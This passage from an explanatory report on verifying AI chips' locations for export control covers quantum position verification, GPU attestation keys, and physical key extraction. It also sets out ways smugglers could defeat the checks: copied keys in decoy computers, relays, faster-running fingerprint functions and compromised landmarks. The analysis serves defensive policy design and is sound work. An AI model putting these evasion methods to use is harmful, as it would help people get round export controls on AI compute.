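Suppose the attacker near V1 holds the qubit. In each time slot, the attacker checks whether V1 has asked for the qubit. If not, it has to teleport the qubit to the other attacker in case V2 has. Each teleportation uses up an entangled pair, so a round with a million slots could take about a million pairs, while the honest prover only receives one qubit and returns it once.

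If the request could come at any instant, no finite amount of entanglement would be enough for the attackers. This doesn't contradict Buhrman and colleagues, whose general attack assumes a finite number of possible message times. With real clocks, that number is finite but grows as clocks improve.

The result assumes that attackers send each other only ordinary messages during the protocol. If they could also send qubits, they could keep replacing the entangled pairs they use. The prover needs a memory that preserves a qubit until the request arrives. In more than one dimension, the verifiers must move to suitable positions for each claim. The guarantee proven for each round is weak, so with Behera and Goyal's explicit constants, the protocol needs about 70 million rounds to limit attackers with too few qubits to a 1 in 1,000 chance of success.

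### Ordinary messages and a quantum computer

Sending qubits over long distances is difficult because photons get lost on the way and the sender has to aim them precisely. Liu and colleagues designed a protocol in which all messages are ordinary data and only the prover needs a quantum computer.

1. V1 sends a function for which every possible output comes from exactly two inputs. V1 has a secret that lets it find both inputs from the output, but nobody else can find such a pair in a reasonable time.
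2. The prover's quantum computer applies the function to a combination of all possible inputs and measures the output, y. This leaves a quantum state that combines the two inputs for y. The prover immediately sends y to the verifiers.
3. A challenge bit from V2 arrives slightly later and determines the basis in which the prover must measure this state. One basis gives one of the two inputs, and the other gives a string that satisfies an equation involving both.
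4. The prover sends the result to both verifiers, who check it using V1's secret.

Practical versions use functions that have these properties only approximately. The prover cannot copy the state. With two copies, it could measure one in each basis and obtain both kinds of answer for the same y. Liu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that even quantum computers cannot efficiently solve Learning with Errors, a problem involving linear equations with small random errors.

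The prover has to send y before it receives the challenge. Otherwise, the first attacker could run the whole computation twice, once for each possible challenge, and send both sets of answers to the second attacker. Once the attackers had the challenge, they would both use the matching set.

Attackers without shared entanglement can pass a single test with probability at most about 3/4. To lower that probability, Liu and colleagues run many tests at once. Running them one after another would not help, because attackers could exchange qubits in one round and use the resulting entanglement in the next. The protocol can also resist a limited amount of entanglement under a stronger assumption about Learning with Errors. The proof of security against unlimited entanglement assumes an ideal hash function.

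The prover's answers also have to be unpredictable, so that if two attackers each ran a copy of an honest prover's quantum computer on the same messages, they would usually get different results and the verifiers would notice. Unpredictability is also the goal of certified randomness, in which an untrusted quantum computer proves that its output is truly random. In *On the Equivalence between Classical Position Verification and Certified Randomness*, Kaleoglu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this connection to convert certain certified randomness protocols into position verification protocols. They also proved that position verification with ordinary messages is equivalent to a relaxed form of certified randomness.

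*Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025) reports generating certified randomness over the internet with a 56-qubit quantum computer. In *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025), a 98-qubit machine kept a quantum state intact for about 0.9 seconds and received the measurement bases only milliseconds before measuring. Kavuri and colleagues say that this experiment demonstrated the main components of such a position check. But each millisecond allowed for processing could let a cheater with faster equipment be 150 km farther away. The same machine performed 276 two-qubit operations in one computation, so a bound of 125 operations would not stop attackers with comparable machines that were fast enough.

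### Lost photons

Attackers can exploit lost photons without entanglement. In the protocol with two long strings, the first attacker guesses the basis, measures the qubit and tells the other attacker the result. Once they have exchanged strings, both know whether the guess was right. If it was, they send the correct answer, and if not, they report that the photon never arrived. They never give a wrong answer and report a loss only half the time, so the verifiers can't accept an honest prover that loses half its photons. May estimates that this limits the basic protocol to a few kilometres of optical fibre.

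One remedy is to make the prover confirm that it has the photon before it can know the basis, so attackers cannot hide a wrong guess by reporting a loss. Another is to have the prover create an entangled pair, keep one photon and send the other to a verifier, who discards the round if the photon doesn't arrive. Both methods require the prover to store a photon, and photons lost in storage or in the prover's detector still count against the prover.

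The verifiers can make up for the slower speed of light in fibre by sending the qubit early and using faster radio or optical links for the strings. Attackers may then have the qubit long before the strings arrive, but May's bound on their operations still applies.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

*Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons* (Kanneworff, Poortvliet and colleagues, 2025) reported first steps with a single-photon source, without proven security against entangled attackers. Three later experiments carried out more complete protocols.

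In *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026) used weak laser pulses with two verifiers 2 km apart. Some pulses contain several photons, so attackers could keep one and forward another. The security analysis therefore assumes that attackers always answer those pulses correctly. Each verifier sent 20 bits per round, and the prover looked up the basis in a terabit of memory. The 10 million rounds took about 5 seconds, and the prover passed all five trials.

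Kavuri and colleagues based their protocol on a Bell test, which detects entanglement from the statistics of the measurement results. The verifiers therefore don't have to trust the photon source or the quantum measuring devices. The prover passed 224 of 232 two-minute runs of a basic version and 102 of 103 four-minute runs of an extended version.

In *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (2026), Kon, Bigagli and colleagues had the prover create the entangled pairs, using commercially available equipment. Only one verifier needed quantum hardware. Collecting the data for the check took 22 minutes.

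| Method | Distance | Photon efficiency | Minimum efficiency | Verified region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak laser pulses | Verifiers 2 km apart | 70% | 50% | 74 m long |
| Bell test | Verifiers 195 m apart | 81% | 67% | About 79 m long |
| Pairs created by the prover | Prover about 60 m away | 20%, at the prover only | 16%, at the prover only | Within 58 m of one verifier and 65 m of the other |

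The minimum efficiencies are theoretical limits for very long runs. The first two also assume no measurement errors. The regions result mostly from delays in the electronics. In the laser experiment, looking up the basis took 117 of the 248 nanoseconds of delay. Kavuri and colleagues say that spools of fibre simulated the distance in that experiment.

All three experiments rule out only attackers with limited resources. Fan-Yuan and colleagues calculate that an attack on their experiment would need at least 10 million perfect entangled pairs per second, over a hundred times what current sources can distribute. At 2 million rounds per second, that is only five pairs per round. The figure also depends on a proof for random functions that, according to Kavuri and colleagues, limits the attackers' combined quantum and classical resources.

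The basic version of the Bell-test experiment rules out attackers who have no entanglement before each round, and the extended version tolerates a small amount. On a scale where a perfect pair counts as 1, the average limit was 0.000008 per round, about 250 times less than the experiment's own source produced. The prover combined one bit from each verifier with XOR. Kavuri and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with two pairs as weakly entangled as the source's could break this version, and they propose using longer bit strings to prevent this.

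Kon and colleagues used strings of only four bits, so their test is secure only if attackers can evaluate the basis function a limited number of times. It also assumes that attackers use the same strategy independently in every round, because one verifier switched its basis too slowly to exclude other strategies. With faster switching but otherwise unchanged performance, excluding those strategies would take about 500 million usable rounds, or roughly a month of data at the rate achieved. Even for the restricted attackers, Kon and colleagues set the chance of wrongly accepting them at 1%, compared with 1 in 2^64 for the Bell test.

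Kon and colleagues expect to need less than a second with better detectors and faster switches. They plan to use longer strings and a standard hash function. They assume that the function behaves randomly, and defend this assumption as widely accepted in cryptography. They add that breaking the function would help attackers only if they did so during the check.

Kon and colleagues estimate that their method could reach more than 100 km with very low-loss fibre, compared with 6 km for the Bell-test equipment and 11 km for the laser equipment. The prover would have to store its photons for longer at greater distances. Their security proof covers only positions on a line between two verifiers, so verifying a position in two or three dimensions needs further analysis.

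### Linking a message to a position

A successful quantum check shows that somebody with suitable equipment was in the verified region, but it doesn't identify them. Buhrman and colleagues designed a way to link a message to the position by including the message in the check.

The prover sends a 1 by completing a position check normally. To send a 0, it sometimes reports that it has no result. Attackers can easily turn a 1 into a 0 by suppressing a reply, but turning a 0 into a 1 requires supplying the missing answer. The prover therefore encodes each bit of its message as a long string, with zeros followed by ones for a 0 and ones followed by zeros for a 1. Changing either string into the other means turning many zeros into ones, which attackers without entanglement cannot reliably do.

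The prover and the verifiers can use such messages to agree on a secret key through quantum key distribution. The key then belongs to whoever was at the verified position, but the protocol does not prevent its owner from copying it or taking it elsewhere.

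## Tying the reply to one physical chip

The 2009 theorem and the quantum protocols concern provers whose only credential is their position. An AI chip can also prove its identity with an attestation key, a secret key inside the chip that it uses to sign statements. If no other device holds that key, a correctly signed reply bounds the distance to that particular chip, and clones cannot interfere when several landmarks combine their bounds.

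IAPS divides a location check into a timing part and a cryptographic proof of identity. It deals mainly with the timing, assumes that the chip can keep its key secret, and leaves many questions about the proof of identity to later research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the main security issue is keeping the key from being extracted, because other chips could use it to pose as the original.

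### How a GPU proves its identity

Most advanced AI chips are GPUs, processors originally designed for graphics. NVIDIA, the leading supplier, publishes few details of how its chips prove their identity. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together the process for the H100 GPU from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages.

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into fuses in the silicon. Nobody can change it afterwards, and only one security processor on the GPU can read it.
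2. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with hashes of its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, to derive a second key. This is the attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for it.
3. On request, the GPU signs a report on its firmware and configuration with the attestation key.
4. The recipient checks a chain of five certificates that leads back to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them.

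A stolen attestation key works until the verifier requires newer firmware, which produces a new key. But a thief who has the secret in the fuses can derive every later key too. NVIDIA could revoke a key it knew was copied, but timing measurements may never reveal the copy, because clones can make their distance bounds consistent with a single device.

### The owner as a man in the middle

Čapkun and Hubaux distinguish external attackers, who cannot authenticate as a legitimate device, from internal attackers, who can. They assume that users have full access to their own devices' keys, so a dishonest user is always an internal attacker. That assumption fails if a chip keeps its key from its owner. The owner possesses the chip and controls its network connection, but cannot forge its signatures.

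| Who has the key | What the owner can do | Corresponding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chip | Delay the chip's messages or relay them over faster links | Mafia fraud |
| The chip and its distant owner | Try to answer before the challenge arrives | Distance fraud |
| The chip and one device near a landmark | Answer that landmark from nearby while the chip is elsewhere | Copied key |
| Several devices in different places | Answer several landmarks as one chip at a false position | Collusion attack |

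In the first case, the chip is an honest prover and its owner is a man in the middle. The distance bound holds no matter how the owner routes the messages or how many accomplices help, though the owner can still exploit any timing slack.

An honest chip could report its own processing time, as in authenticated ranging, but then the landmark would have to trust the chip's clock. Suppose signing normally takes 1 millisecond and the owner makes the clock run 1% fast. The chip finishes in 0.99 milliseconds but reports 1 millisecond, so it appears 1.5 km closer than it is. That error is negligible for a country-level check, but it becomes serious if the chip's computation takes seconds.

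### An owner who wants the key copied

Most defences against terrorist fraud assume that the prover does not want to share its key. But an AI chip's attestation key gives access to nothing that the chip's owner wants to protect from an accomplice. The accomplice is probably a server that the owner also controls, and the purpose of the attack is to put a copy of the key on that server.

A protocol that deliberately leaks the key to accomplices could help the owner of an AI chip obtain its key. The owner controls the chip's connection to the landmark, and so is well placed to carry out the key-recovery attack on Reid and colleagues' design. Later protocols such as SKI prevent outsiders from recovering the key, but they cannot deter an owner who already has it, so the hardware must keep the key from the owner.

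### Kent's secret-key tag

Kent showed that a tag containing a protected secret can be located securely even if attackers share unlimited entanglement, which is enough to break every quantum protocol that relies on position alone.

In the one-dimensional version, the tag sits between two laboratories. Each laboratory sends the tag a random bit, timed so that both bits arrive together. The two bits select one of four secret key bits in the tag's memory. The tag immediately returns the selected bit to both laboratories and never releases the other three.

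Suppose an attacker moves the tag closer to one laboratory. The bit from the other laboratory now arrives too late, so the attacker has to feed the tag a guess. Half the time the guess is wrong and the tag releases the wrong key bit. The attacker must then guess the right key bit, so the chance of answering correctly is 3/4 per round, as in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol. Entanglement doesn't help because it gives the attacker no information about the bits in the tag's memory.

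Kent allows the attacker to control everything outside the tag and the laboratories, jam signals, send signals through the tag, and move it. The tag does not need a trusted clock, but it must answer in negligible time. The attacker must also be unable to read the secret bits by any means or change how the tag works. The laboratories must have had one chance to share the secret bits with the tag in private, which for an AI chip could happen at the factory.

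Kent uses quantum key distribution to replace the secret bits that the tag uses up, but a chip could store enough bits in ordinary memory to work without quantum key distribution for a long time. In his four-laboratory scheme, each question uses two key bits, so a round with all four laboratories uses eight. A gigabyte of secret bits would last a billion rounds, enough for one 100-round check an hour for more than 1,000 years. Each laboratory would need to store its own quarter of a gigabyte for every chip, or 250 terabytes for a million chips. Using an attestation key avoids this storage but relies on attackers having limited computing power.

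Both designs depend on the device keeping its secret, and an exported AI chip may spend years in a building that the attacker owns.

### What NVIDIA's protections cover

NVIDIA's attestation is part of Confidential Computing, a feature that protects a cloud customer's data from whoever operates the server. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* lists the threats the feature covers, including software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as placing a device on the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer to read the data passing through. It puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, so NVIDIA does not promise to stop them, though they may still fail.

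*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes adversaries by their resources. Companies that want to avoid licensing costs would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware or software, which current techniques can in principle prevent. On physical attacks, it quotes a RAND report, which found that the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself".

Someone who physically possesses a chip can attack it in several ways. According to *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), side-channel attacks infer secrets from by-products of computation, such as power use and timing. Fault attacks make the chip malfunction in ways that help the attacker, and read-out attacks use laboratory equipment meant for finding manufacturing defects. *NonSense* (2026) describes a newer class of attack that freezes a chip's state and infers its memory contents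 from reflected signals. The paper covers FPGAs, which are reprogrammable chips, so its findings may not carry over to GPUs.

Modern GPUs are difficult targets. Gu and colleagues note that opening a GPU's package has a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon because of the layers of dense wiring. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the most advanced chips have features too small for most common ion-beam circuit-editing tools to resolve. This limits attacks that alter the circuits, but side-channel attacks do not require any alteration.

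The damage matters because a smuggler wants to use the chip. Extracting a GPU's key doesn't help the smuggler if it destroys the GPU, since every other smuggled GPU has to answer with its own key. The smuggler needs a method that leaves the chip working, and has to repeat it on every chip. A flaw in the firmware could be much more useful, since the same attack might then work on thousands of chips without opening any of them.

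### A warning from server processors

Attacks on other processors show how quickly the cost of physical access can fall. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors by observing the traffic between the processor and its memory. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a setup. The processors had the latest security updates, and Intel's attestation system classed them as fully trusted.

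Intel (2025) responded that its protections still did not cover this type of physical attack. The attack shows that a hobbyist can afford some attacks that manufacturers exclude. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, but its device identity key is readable only inside the GPU, so the attack on Intel's keys does not show that anyone can extract NVIDIA's.

After the disclosure, several operators of affected systems began checking that their processors were in trusted data centres. That remedy is circular for AI chips, because the key is meant to help show where the chip is.

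### Enclosures that respond to tampering

A sealed enclosure around the chip could protect the key better. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes enclosures that show signs of tampering and others that disable the chip when someone tries to open them. Manufacturers have used similar enclosures for decades to protect small cryptographic processors. Nobody has publicly broken the current devices from IBM and Private Machines, but it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out far more heat than these devices do.

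A physically unclonable function (PUF) can link the key to the enclosure. A PUF produces a value from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can deliberately reproduce. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes enclosures that act as PUFs and provide the key for encrypting the secrets inside. Opening such an enclosure changes its physical properties, so the key is lost and the secrets become unreadable.

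Estimates of when such protection could be ready depend on whom it has to stop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that developing an enclosure with a secure processor would take one to two years, and that mass-producing it and retrofitting existing chips would take another year. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites leading firms' estimates of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance against well-resourced states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that chips without sufficiently secure features may need to be replaced.

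### Moving the chip without the key

An owner can also cheat without copying the key if the key is stored in a separate part from the one that does the computing. The owner leaves the part with the key near the landmark and moves the other part away.

The H100's device identity key is in the GPU's own silicon, so it moves with the GPU. Some systems also have a separate security chip made by Microchip. According to Gu and colleagues, this chip checks firmware when the system starts, but the attestation key comes from the secret inside the GPU.

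*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a firmware update that gives each chip a unique key for location checking, stored in a trusted platform module (TPM) "or similar solution". A TPM protects keys, and in many servers it is a separate chip on the motherboard. If the key were in such a TPM, the owner could leave the motherboard near the landmark and take the GPU abroad. The key therefore needs to be in the GPU itself, or the GPU has to contribute something to the timed reply that no other component can supply.

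The boundary is less clear in a processor made of several pieces of silicon, called chiplets. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* says most proposals for such processors put the security functions in a central chiplet. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* identifies the connections between chiplets as a possible weak point, because an attacker might be able to take the package apart and reassemble it. Separating chiplets is much harder than removing a GPU from a motherboard, but an attacker who did it would not have to read the key.

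The GPU has to sign the landmark's challenge, and the landmark has to time the arrival of that signature. If the landmark instead timed an ordinary network reply from the server and collected the GPU's signature separately, a cheap computer near the landmark could send the fast reply and fetch the signature from a GPU anywhere in the world. A similar gap let Chuang and colleagues use their forged Intel attestations to present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own, without extracting a key from the GPU.

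### Fingerprints instead of keys

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying a GPU by its manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. They argue that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract a key using ion beams or laser microscopes. A fingerprint that depends on the whole GPU is also harder to separate from the computing silicon than a stored key.

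The method races the GPU's many processing units against each other. Each unit repeatedly tries to read a shared counter and increase it by one, and the values it reads show when it got its turn. Small differences between GPUs affect the order of these turns. The verifier chooses a number, called the seed, that determines which threads take part and how long they wait, so each seed produces a different fingerprint.

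Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. Later, a landmark would send one of these seeds as its challenge, time the reply and compare the result with the record. It would use each seed only once, because otherwise the owner could store the answer and replay it after moving the chip.

Tee and Happel ran the function 10 times with each of two seeds on each of 24 rented H200 GPUs, for 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the record and the other two as tests. They matched every test run to the most similar recorded run with the same seed. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

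These figures measure how well the method tells 24 known GPUs apart. A landmark instead has to decide whether a reply is close enough to the record of the one GPU that should answer. If it looked for the closest match, an unrecorded GPU would still match a recorded one. The landmark therefore needs a limit on how much a fingerprint may differ, but Tee and Happel found that runs on the same GPU occasionally vary a lot. A looser limit would reject the correct GPU less often but make it easier for a substitute to pass. Accepting the better of two runs also gives a substitute two chances.

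### The cost of a three-second reply

Each run of the function takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark's time limit has to include. If an owner can make the function run faster, the time saved can cover extra signal travel.

| Reduction in running time | Time saved | Extra distance, fibre | Extra distance, vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.29 ms | 29 km | 44 km |
| 0.1% | 2.9 ms | 290 km | 440 km |
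| 1% | 29 ms | 2,900 km | 4,350 km |
| 7% | 203 ms | 20,300 km | 30,500 km |

A 1% reduction in running time can hide about 2,900 km of fibre. With a 7% reduction, the chip could be anywhere on Earth, since no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might optimise the function or overclock the GPU (run it above its normal speed). Ordinary variation in running time causes the same problem, because a time limit that accepts slow honest runs leaves spare time on fast ones.

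Moving the fingerprint outside the timed exchange does not solve this. The landmark could time a fast signature and ask for the fingerprint afterwards, but a device with a copied key could then sign near the landmark while the real GPU supplied the fingerprint from far away.

Much shorter runs would reduce the problem. If a run took 1 millisecond, a 1% speed-up would hide only 1 km of fibre. The landmark could repeat the exchange many times with a new seed each time, as distance-bounding protocols do with single bits. However, each run would contain far less information about the GPU, and Tee and Happel's results for runs of 2.9 seconds do not show that such short runs would be enough to recognise it.

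*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses a different fingerprint based on how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory. One measurement of the whole GPU takes about 2.5 seconds. Alpay and Alpay argue that combining the fingerprint with network timing prevents relays, because a proxy near the landmark cannot reproduce the enrolled GPU's fingerprint. But in their tests, the landmarks timed network replies from the host computer, while the GPU measurements were a separate stream of data. A proxy could send the network replies and let the distant GPU supply the fingerprint.

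### Scale, stability and simulation

Tee and Happel say that their method needs more research in three areas before anyone can rely on it. The first is scale. With 24 GPUs there are 276 pairs that the method could confuse, but with a million there are about 500 billion. Telling that many GPUs apart would probably take more runs, both for the record and for each check. Recording is already slow, since eight runs for one seed take 23 seconds, and recording a new seed for every day of five years would take almost 12 hours per GPU.

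A fingerprint must also stay the same for the life of the chip, including after transport, restarts and changes in temperature. Alpay and Alpay found that their fingerprint barely changed during six hours of heavy use on one GPU, but this is little evidence of how it would hold up over years of ageing. They also compared GPUs of different models, and relied on earlier work for the claim that fingerprints can distinguish two GPUs of the same model. Tee and Happel suggest handling any drift by modelling the changes or recording each GPU under a range of conditions.

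The hardest condition to establish is that nobody can produce the right fingerprint in time without the GPU. With 32-bit seeds, an owner would need almost 400 years to run every seed on one GPU, so storing all the fingerprints in advance is impractical. But the owner could collect about 124,000 fingerprints in 100 hours and use them to build a model that predicts the rest. A successful model would let the owner reply without the GPU. Tee and Happel expect that ruling this out would take several rounds of attempted attacks and improvements, ideally with the manufacturer's knowledge of how the GPU works.

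They also suggest developing many fingerprinting functions, so that an owner who had broken all the known ones could still face a new one. The manufacturer would need to record each GPU's outputs for the new functions before selling it and keep them secret until they were needed. If a customer already has the GPU, someone would first have to bring it back to a trusted place.

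## What the results mean for locating AI chips

A landmark can check an AI chip by sending it a random number, timing the signed reply, and converting the whole round-trip time into a distance at the speed of light in vacuum. What the result proves depends on the claim being checked and on what the chip's owner can do. In the table, "holds" means the owner cannot get a chip accepted when the claim is false. Checking a declared site takes several landmarks around it, each with a time limit that the chip must meet.

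| The owner can | Within d of a landmark | Outside a restricted country | At the declared site | In a building that houses a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only add delay | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Use faster private links | Holds with a vacuum-speed limit | Holds with a vacuum-speed limit | Holds with vacuum-speed limits | Holds with a vacuum-speed limit |
| Put one copied key in a decoy | Fails if the decoy is within d | Fails if the decoy is close enough to any landmark | Fails if the decoy is at the site | Fails only if the decoy is in the building |
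| Put copies in several places | Same as one decoy | Same as one decoy | Fails even with no device at the site | Fails only if a copy is in the building |
| Control one landmark | Fails at that landmark | Fails if that landmark's result is enough | Holds if another landmark's limit excludes the chip | Fails if it is the verifier in the building |

Adding delay doesn't help a chip's owner here, because each landmark checks only whether the reply arrived within its time limit. Gill and colleagues used delay to fool geolocation methods that reported the centre of a region instead of checking replies against a limit. Faster links help the owner only if the operator has chosen a looser limit, based on fibre speed or ordinary Internet routes.

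Discs drawn from Internet timings are usually tens or hundreds of kilometres across, so the landmarks can confirm that a chip is in the area where their discs overlap, but not that it is at its declared address.

### Tokyo or Shanghai

IAPS works through two examples with real network delays. In both, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. In the first, the company installs the chip in central Tokyo. The average one-way delay between data centres in the two cities is 4.665 milliseconds, which at fibre speed puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka. No part of China is that close, so the chip passes.

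In the second example, the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The one-way delay is now 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 4,848 km from the landmark. That distance does not rule out China, and IAPS treats this as a reason to investigate.

The chip in Tokyo passes by a narrow margin. The nearest Chinese territory is a corner of Jilin province, next to Russia and North Korea, about 960 km from Osaka. At vacuum speed, the same delay gives a bound of 1,400 km, which includes that corner and Shanghai, about 1,370 km away. To rule out China at vacuum speed, a reply must reach the Osaka landmark within 6.4 milliseconds. The honest chip's reply takes 9.3 milliseconds, so the chip would fail even though Tokyo is only 400 km from Osaka.

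A landmark in Tokyo would solve this. The nearest part of China is about 1,080 km from there, so the limit is 7.2 milliseconds, and a chip across the city should answer well within that. IAPS suggests one landmark for each major city or subregion in East Asia, and thinks several dozen would probably be enough worldwide.

The buyer in Shanghai can't pass the test by adding delay. A perfectly straight private fibre to Osaka would have a round trip of 13.7 milliseconds, which exceeds even the 9.6-millisecond limit based on fibre speed. But if the operator raised the limit to 14 milliseconds so that chips with slow connections elsewhere in Japan could pass, the buyer could pass too by using such a fibre.

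Beating the 9.6-millisecond limit from Shanghai would take an almost perfect radio or laser path. IAPS suspects such links may not be practical, because switching between fibre and another medium at each end adds delay. It also suggests that route tracing and Internet providers' records could reveal the links.

### Late replies from honest owners

Treating a late reply as "unverified" is a safe default, because a slow network can keep an honest chip from passing but cannot help a smuggled one pass. The result becomes less useful as more honest chips fail.

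Suppose smugglers have diverted 10,000 of a million exported chips. If half of the legitimate chips fail to respond within the time limit, which IAPS considers possible when the limit assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the unverified list contains 495,000 legitimate chips and at most 10,000 smuggled ones. At most about 2% of the chips on the list are then smuggled. If nearby landmarks and repeated measurements reduce the failures to one legitimate chip in a thousand, the list contains only 990 legitimate chips, and up to 91% of the chips on it are smuggled.

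The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, could not follow up the longer list. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. BIS would have fewer cases to investigate than failed chips, though, since thousands of failures may come from one data centre with a poor connection.

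The number of acceptable false alarms also depends on the penalty for failing a location check. IAPS mentions chips that stop working if nobody can verify their location, and a milder version that slows the connections between chips until the owner explains. With an automatic shutdown, a damaged cable could put an honest data centre out of action, whereas an investigator who starts with a phone call can tolerate far more false alarms.

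Avellar and Grunewald point out that timing works only once someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network. Before then the chip cannot reply, so one that smugglers have diverted in transit looks the same as one waiting in a warehouse.

### One decoy is enough

To show that a chip is outside China, the owner needs only one landmark to accept it. If the buyer in Shanghai has copied the chip's key, they can keep using the GPU there and put the copy in an ordinary computer in Osaka. That computer signs the Osaka landmark's challenges and passes easily.

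This attack doesn't require carefully chosen delays or cooperation between sites. Adding landmarks can make it easier, because the owner has more places to put the decoy. Checking the declared site is somewhat stricter, because the decoy has to be near that site.

One decoy can also answer for many chips, because a key takes up very little memory and each check requires only one signature. The landmark could try to overload the decoy by challenging 10,000 chips at once. But if a signature takes 0.1 milliseconds and the limit is 7 milliseconds, the owner would need about 140 processor cores, which a few servers can provide.

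### What the theorem adds

An owner who cannot put a decoy at the declared site, perhaps because someone else owns the site or guards check what comes in, can use the multi-site attack instead. The owner extracts a key and places copies of it closer to the landmarks than the site is. Each copy is made by sending a file, so the extra expense is a rented server in each place.

The 2009 theorem shows that adding landmarks or combining their challenges in a more elaborate protocol does not restore security once the key is lost, as long as the copies can be placed between the landmarks and the site. Hiding some landmarks makes the attack harder, at least until the owner works out where they are, but it does not stop a decoy at the site itself. Adding landmarks still helps honest chips pass under strict limits.

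A verifier inside the building avoids the multi-site attack, but signing is too slow to confirm that the chip is in the building too. As with the door reader, allowing 0.1 milliseconds for signing would let a copy that signs faster pass from almost 15 km away, so the check would confirm only the city. Confirming the building would require the chip to have a dedicated circuit for the fast single-bit replies of a distance-bounding protocol.

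The operator also has to trust a verifier that sits on the owner's premises. The owner could try to open it, or move it to Shanghai together with the chips. Outside landmarks could time the verifier's replies to check that it is still in the area, but then its key needs the same protection as the chip's key.

### An owner who controls a landmark

The operator relies on each landmark to report accurate timings. An owner who broke into the Osaka landmark could make it report 9 milliseconds for a reply from Shanghai that took 48. The real chip would supply the signature, so the owner wouldn't need to copy its key.

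If one landmark's acceptance is enough to show that a chip is outside China, an owner who controls that landmark can cheat. Requiring two landmarks to accept would prevent this, but every honest owner's chip would then need two landmarks nearby. To fake a declared site, the owner has to control every landmark whose limit the real chip cannot meet. For example, if the chip is in Shanghai and the declared site is in Tokyo with three landmarks close around it, the owner has to control all three.

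Methods that estimate a position are more vulnerable. IAPS cites a 2021 study by Jiang and colleagues in which an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted the estimate by about 700 km. It also warns against placing landmarks where an adversary can physically access them. Landmarks inside China would make position estimates more precise, but the Chinese military could access the hardware. Verifying that a chip is outside China doesn't require any landmarks there.

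Proposals also differ on who should run the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald give the job to chip makers. CSET recommends a trusted third party, certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET's arrangement seems safer, because a chip maker earns money from the sales that a failed check would call into question.

### What a copied key costs

IAPS and Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost of landmarks and software, but not the cost of copying a key. How that cost changes with the number of chips is still fairly clear. If an owner wants to copy the keys of N chips, the average cost per chip is

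C = F/N + m + pV,

where F is the one-off cost of developing a method, m is the cost of applying it to one chip, p is the chance of ruining the chip and V is the chip's value.

In an invented example, a chip is worth $30,000, and a laboratory method costs $1 million to develop and $2,000 per chip to apply, and ruins one chip in ten. Counting the ruined chips, the method costs someone with 100 chips $15,000 per chip, half of what a chip is worth, and someone with 10,000 chips $5,100 per chip. If the $1 million instead buys a firmware flaw that works on every chip without opening it, the cost for 10,000 chips falls to $100 each.

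High development costs deter small smugglers much more than large ones. Smugglers brought an estimated 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Spread over that many chips, even a $100 million research programme would cost only about $220 per chip. Having to open every chip in a laboratory, and losing many in the process, would deter a large buyer.

### Registries, inspections and return requests

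A registry would record who owns each chip and where it should be. IAPS expects this to make cheating much harder for owners who can only manipulate delays, because they would need chips registered near the place where they use them. A registry would also reveal a chip that stops answering or answers from near the wrong city. IAPS adds that a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time may mean someone has moved it, although a change in the network can look the same. None of this exposes a decoy that has answered from the registered site since the start.

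An inspector who visited that site could notice that it had no GPUs, but owners can also fake what an inspector sees. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker. According to the indictment, the smugglers replaced servers they had shipped to China with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

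Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, and note that a signature from a powered-on chip is stronger evidence than a serial number. A replica with a copied key could also produce that signature. To detect the replica, the inspector would have to give the machine a calculation that only a real GPU could finish in time.

Another approach is random return requests, in which BIS would pick chips from the registry and give their owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A copied key would not help an owner meet the request, because the owner would have to produce the chip itself.

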